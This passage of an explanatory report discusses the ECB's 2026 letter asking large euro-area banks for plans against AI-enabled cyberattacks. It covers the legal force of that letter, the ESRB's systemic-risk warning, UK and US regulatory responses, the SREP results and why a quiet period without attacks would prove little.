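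If the intruder reaches the payment system and encrypts its data, the bank needs the measures in the sixth area, which covers response, recovery and information sharing. It has to cut the intruder off, keep essential payments going by other means and restore the data from back-ups that the intruder could not reach. It must also make sure that the restored system no longer contains the intruder's account. Buch suggested exercises with very fast attacks, zero-days that affect many systems at once, and failures of cloud services. Other banks may use the same gateway. If the first bank tells them the address the intruder connected from, they can search their own logs for it that evening.

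### What Buch left to the banks

Buch did not specify how many hours or days banks had to install a patch. She also set no minimum budget, common format for the plan or deadline for completing the measures. Each bank could propose its own timetable. She did not name Mythos or Anthropic.

There is a good argument against a single time limit for patches. Forty-eight hours would be far too long for the gateway in the example, but might be too short for an old archive system that isn't connected to the internet and could easily break if patched in a hurry. A bank might also treat the limit as a target and take the full 48 hours when it could have finished in six.

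However, banks are hard to compare without a common measure. Suppose one bank promises to repair 95% of critical flaws within seven days, and another promises to repair them in five days on average. Nobody can tell from these figures which bank will be safer. Even without setting a limit, the ECB could have avoided much of this problem by asking every bank for the same few figures.

For technical detail, Buch referred banks to 13 publications by other organisations. Five came from UK bodies and two from EU bodies (CERT-EU and the cyber security agency ENISA). She left the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption for a separate letter, but wrote that banks had to start preparing for it now.

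### Which parts were binding?

Buch based her requests on DORA in general terms. DORA requires a bank's board to approve its framework for managing IT risks and specifies terms for contracts with IT suppliers, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains. But Buch cited no article of DORA that obliges a bank to send its supervisor such a plan by a particular date.

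| Part of the letter | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Manage IT risks, detect attacks, respond to incidents and control suppliers | Binding under DORA |
| Fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found | Binding if the ECB had imposed a requirement or the weakness breaches DORA |
| Assess the threat and send a plan by 31 October | Supervisory expectation |
| Take the specific actions in the first annex | Mostly suggestions, "provided for consideration" |
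| Consult the 13 publications in the second annex | Advice from other organisations |

The line between the letter's suggestions and banks' legal duties is not always clear. The annex lists an accurate inventory of systems as an action for consideration, but a bank that does not know what systems it has can hardly show that it manages their risks as DORA requires. The law firm A&O Shearman told banks to treat "compliance with the letter" as an immediate priority, which was sensible even though most of the letter was not legally binding.

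Buch's letter did not threaten fines or formal sanctions, but the ECB could turn its expectations into binding requirements and then penalise a bank for not meeting them. The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe's big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* reported that the request carried no fines and that banks ignoring it faced no formal sanction. This is accurate about the letter but misleading about what could happen to a bank that falls short.

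The ECB's powers come from a 2013 regulation, which the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1* reproduces. If a bank sent no plan, the ECB could formally demand the information, which the bank would have to supply. If the plan revealed serious weaknesses, the ECB could order the bank to strengthen its controls, reduce the risks in its systems or hold more capital. It could also restrict the bank's business. The ECB can use these powers without proving that a bank has broken a particular rule, if a supervisory review finds that the bank's arrangements do not ensure sound management of its risks.

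The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice the profit from the breach, for intentionally or negligently breaching certain EU laws. Whether it could fine a bank directly for breaching DORA depends on the penalties EU law provides for that breach. If it cannot, it may require a national authority to open proceedings. Separate sanctions apply when a bank disobeys an ECB decision.

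A case about climate risk shows how an expectation can lead to a penalty. The ECB published a guide on the subject in 2020, found shortcomings in 2022 and gave each bank deadlines for fixing them. In February 2024 it adopted a binding decision requiring Crédit Agricole to assess by 31 May which climate and environmental risks were material to it. The bank was 75 days late, and in February 2026 the ECB (2026) announced penalty payments of €7,551,050, or about €100,700 for each day of delay.

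This process can be slow. In the same case, the penalty came more than five years after the guide and two years after the binding decision. The ECB must normally hear a bank before adopting a supervisory decision, though it can act provisionally without doing so if it urgently needs to prevent significant damage to the financial system. If open AI models catch up with Mythos within months, regular pressure from a JST is likely to improve a bank's defences more than a fine imposed years later.

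The Next Web also reported that the ECB might use the plans to rank banks and put pressure on those that were behind. Buch wrote about comparing the plans to identify trends, challenges and areas for improvement, but did not mention a ranking.

The letter did not apply to the smaller banks that national authorities supervise, but A&O Shearman expected those authorities, including Germany's BaFin, to make similar demands. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) took a gentler approach to the whole financial sector. In their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, they "encourage" firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage AI-enabled attacks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ESAs stressed that firms faced no new requirements.

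### Why the ESRB called the risk systemic

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as Buch's letter. The warning mentions the ECB's request for plans by 31 October, so either the ECB had already settled that part of the letter in June, or the ESRB updated the warning before publishing it. The ESRB publicly welcomed the letter, but this was not an independent endorsement because the ECB's president chairs the ESRB.

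The ESRB rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). A risk is systemic when it threatens the financial system as a whole. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) bases this assessment on the fact that financial institutions use much of the same software and many of the same suppliers, so a single flaw can expose many of them.

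With less time for repairs, many institutions could be open to attack at the same time. Disruption could then spread through payments and shared suppliers, and the public could lose confidence even in banks that nobody had attacked.

Shared software can make many banks fail at once, even if each bank fails no more often. If each of 100 banks is unable to make payments on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, one bank fails every ten days on average, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If every failure instead comes from a flaw in a product that all the banks use, all 100 fail together, about once every three years. Each bank still fails on one day in 1,000, so a supervisor who looked at the banks one at a time would not see the difference.

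The ESRB also described how such a crisis might develop. Its scenarios included a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks and coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems, according to Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Misinformation could make the damage worse, and people might withdraw money from companies or countries that seemed less secure.

The ESRB also had a political concern, that the leading AI companies are outside the EU. It called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It warned that giving access only to certain kinds of institution, or only in some countries, would fragment the EU's financial market. Linklaters reports that the European Commission and ENISA planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI providers could give EU organisations access.

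The argument about shared software is convincing, as the CrowdStrike outage illustrates, and it holds even if Mythos is not a breakthrough. The ESRB was less clear about how long the danger would last. It wrote that systemic cyber risk could rise permanently, but also that institutions faced a "transitional period" until AI strengthened their defences over the next few years. Both statements can be true only if better defences offset only part of the increase.

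There was also little evidence of actual harm. In its background paper, the ESRB acknowledged that data on real-world use of these models were limited. A&O Shearman notes that an ESA report in June found that relatively few major IT incidents involved cyber security. But that report probably mostly covered the period before Mythos, so it is weak evidence against a warning about future harm.

### How the UK and the United States responded

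The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury jointly issued the UK statement of 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Buch included the statement in her list of publications, and much of its advice is the same as hers. In the FCA's published text, the authorities also suggest that firms check their insurance, which Buch did not mention.

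The ECB relied on rules already in force and also required each large bank to write down what it would do and by when. The UK authorities set no deadline and asked for no plans, but they referred to their existing rules on operational resilience, so UK firms could not simply ignore the subject.

Canepa described the ECB's approach as more prescriptive than that of other major central banks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" on 7 July but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. The ECB had held a similar meeting in May, so the approaches differed mainly in what the ECB asked for afterwards. On 2 September the FCA published findings from a review of how frontier AI might affect several firms' cyber resilience, according to Paul Hastings' *Daily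 Financial Regulation Update* (2026).

*When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, found that financial authorities were generally strengthening existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI-enabled attacks. The ECB took the same approach. *When machines attack* states that established practices now need greater "speed and intensity".

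US regulators had no formal equivalent of the ECB's letter when the ECB met its banks in May. That spring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that banks with timely patching and stronger login checks would be better protected against AI-enabled attacks. The law firm Orrick (2026) summarised this as part of a report on risks, not as requirements. US agencies also planned to ask for information about how banks manage the risks of their AI models, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). That project concerned the AI that banks use, not the AI that attackers might use.

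Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, mentioned Mythos in a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May. She said that better ways of finding flaws could also help firms fix them. On 7 July she called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. Canepa contrasted this remark with the ECB's letter. But Bowman was mainly discussing how banks adopt AI, so the remark is weak evidence of how strictly the Federal Reserve would treat poor cyber defences.

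Later US action did not close the gap. On 16 July US banking agencies promised to tell banks within 72 hours of discovering a major breach of confidential supervisory information (Federal Reserve, 2026). This resembles the assurance AFME had wanted from the ECB, but it commits the agencies, not the banks. On 2 September the Federal Reserve Board released updated resources on frontier AI and cyber security. Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* said they could help banks.

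Two days later, the Federal Reserve warned that frontier models could reportedly find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks at machine speed. eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026) reported that the Fed also acknowledged that an official assessment in 2025 rated its information security programme "not effective". No US regulator appears to have followed the ECB in publicly asking all the large banks it supervises for an action plan by a fixed date.

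## Are euro-area banks better protected than they were in May?

Euro-area banks are probably a little better protected than they were in May, but the evidence is thin. The ECB was still assessing banks' action plans in December. Its 2026 review found IT and cyber security weaknesses at almost all the banks it covered, but it mostly describes the banks' security before they could act on Buch's letter. The ECB's incident figures are even less useful, because they don't separate attacks that used AI from other incidents.

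A bank can also improve its defences and still be in more danger if attackers improve faster. In the earlier example, a bank that patched every 30 days was exposed for about 4.3 days on average when attackers needed 14 days to build an exploit. If it now patches every 15 days but attackers need only half an hour, its average exposure rises to about 7.5 days.

### What banks have planned and done

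Buch said on 7 December that the ECB was assessing the plans and would share its findings with banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The ECB had told euro-area finance ministers much the same a month earlier. Comparing the plans takes time because Buch did not set a common format.

A plan doesn't show that a bank has repaired anything, though writing one may have helped, for example by making a board notice that nobody had a full list of the bank's servers.

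Banks' widespread use of AI is not good evidence of better defences either. More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, but the ECB's examples are fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer services. Elderson had asked banks to use AI to look for flaws in their own systems, which is a different task. A bank can run a customer chatbot without ever having scanned its own code, and it then has to protect the chatbot as well.

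In a more concrete change, HSBC's technology teams will pause non-mandatory system changes to concentrate on cyber security, EconoTimes reported on 4 December. The reported reasons were warnings about rapid AI development and about threats to encryption. HSBC is based in London and the ECB supervises only its euro-area business, so the decision is weak evidence that the ECB's letter worked.

Postponing other IT changes is a sensible way to make room for more patches, since changes to IT systems are the most common cause of downtime at banks. Suppose a bank installs 500 patches and makes 2,000 other changes a year, and one in 500 of either kind causes an outage. The bank can expect five outages a year, or seven if the number of patches triples. Postponing half of the other changes brings the number back to five and frees engineers to test the patches.

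AFME had wanted the ECB to delay inspections to free up specialists, but HSBC is delaying its own projects instead. A long pause could do harm, because the projects counted as non-mandatory may include replacing unsupported systems that still work.

### What the 2026 review measured

The ECB published the results of the 2026 SREP on 19 November. The review covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). If the widely quoted figure of 92% refers to all of them, it corresponds to 99 banks.

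These banks had weaknesses in digital security, outside suppliers or IT controls, as the Italian article *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026) explains. A weakness in any one area is enough under that definition, so a bank with gaps in its oversight of one supplier could count the same as a bank that cannot restore its payment system from back-ups.

Walker's other figure, that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor scores, is a better guide to how serious the problems were. That is about 80 banks, so perhaps 20 more had weaknesses but avoided a poor score.

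Those scores were probably for IT or operational risk, not for the bank as a whole. SREP scores run from 1, the best, to 4, and the average overall score in the previous year's review was 2.5, according to the ECB (2025). If the average was similar in 2026 and "poor" means a 3 or a 4, three-quarters of banks could have scored poorly overall only if nearly all the others scored a 1.

The SREP produces scores, capital requirements and instructions to fix particular problems. It has no pass mark, although *Sicurezza informatica banche* describes the 108 banks as having passed an examination of their capital. The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027, so the cyber weaknesses did not lead to a large general increase. That is reasonable, because extra capital does not repair IT systems.

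The SREP results cannot show whether Buch's letter worked. The SREP normally relies largely on data from the end of the previous year, plus what supervisors learn during the cycle. Buch sent the letter in July, and the ECB published the results in November, while it was still assessing banks' plans. A bank that began patching faster in August may have received little or no credit for it.

Even with later data, the 92% figure would be a poor measure of progress. A bank that fixes 19 of its 20 weaknesses still counts as having weaknesses. The figure can also rise when banks learn more about their own systems. If a bank completes its inventory and discovers 50 forgotten servers, supervisors may record a new problem.

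It would be more useful to know how many old findings banks have closed, how serious the remaining ones are, and how long critical flaws stay open on systems that outsiders can reach. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities repeated the ECB's call in August to fix outstanding findings without delay. They also said that supervisors were already putting more emphasis on AI-related threats, and on what firms had done about them, in discussions with financial firms.

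Better comparative data will take a while. The ECB postponed its IT Risk Questionnaire, so banks have until February 2027 to submit their answers. If the ECB keeps to its usual calendar, it will publish the next SREP results in November 2027, a year and a half after the meeting.

### The priorities for 2027–29

*Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) sets out the risks that ECB supervisors will concentrate on in those years. The ECB published it on the same day as the SREP results and said in its press release that the focus was banks' financial and operational resilience.

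*Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), which the ECB published about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, already listed "operational resilience and ICT capabilities" as the second priority. The ECB has therefore kept AI-enabled attacks within its existing work on IT risk, as it did in the July letter. Because this priority is broad and predates Mythos, it is little evidence that banks are better protected than they were in May.

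### What is known about attacks since May

Attackers have used AI more since the meeting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen but were not novel. The FBI warned about AI-enabled attacks on 5 December. Neither statement was specifically about euro-area banks.

If the attacks are not novel, the measures the ECB has been requesting for years should still work against many of them, provided banks implement those measures quickly enough.

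The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, thinks attackers have the advantage in the short term, according to Bonini's *Intelligenza artificiale, la BCE* (2026). His warning appeared on 16 November, the day the ECB published Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a special feature on AI and cyber risk.

Also on 16 November, EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reported that about one in five cyber incidents affecting euro-area banks started at an outside provider. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents. "Cyber incident" evidently includes both attacks and accidents, such as faulty updates.

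This makes the total number of incidents a poor guide to the threat from AI. Suppose banks report 200 major incidents in a year, 20 of them attacks. If attacks double and nothing else changes, the total rises by only 10%, to 220. Normal variation in the number of failed updates could easily hide that change.

The one-in-five figure may also understate suppliers' importance, since one supplier's failure can affect many banks. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of IT failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because DORA covers many kinds of financial firm, not only euro-area banks.

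### Why a quiet period would prove little

These figures don't show whether a frontier model has already helped someone attack a euro-area bank. Investigators may find the flaw an intruder used and the commands the intruder ran, but an exploit written by a model can look just like one written by a person. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, so AI companies may have no record of what they asked. A bank may also take months to notice an intruder, and its reports to supervisors are confidential.

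Even a complete record showing no serious attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because such attacks are rare, as the ECB pointed out in 2024. Suppose that before Mythos a serious attack on a euro-area bank happened once every five years on average, and that attacks were independent. The table shows the probability of six months without a serious attack if AI had made them more frequent.

| How often serious attacks happen on average | Chance of none in six months |
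|---|---|
| Once every five years | 90% |
| Twice as often | 82% |
| Five times as often | 61% |

Six months without a serious attack would therefore be the most likely outcome even if the danger had grown fivefold. Such a period would be evidence against a much larger increase, such as an increase to one serious attack a month, but it would not show whether the danger had grown modestly or not at all.

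Supervisors could learn more from the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. A bank can often tell from its logs when an attack began, even if nobody knows who or what wrote the exploit. If the time between patch and attack fell from weeks to hours at many banks, attackers would have become faster in the way Elderson feared. Supervisors could see this even in failed attacks, before a successful one stopped a bank from making payments.
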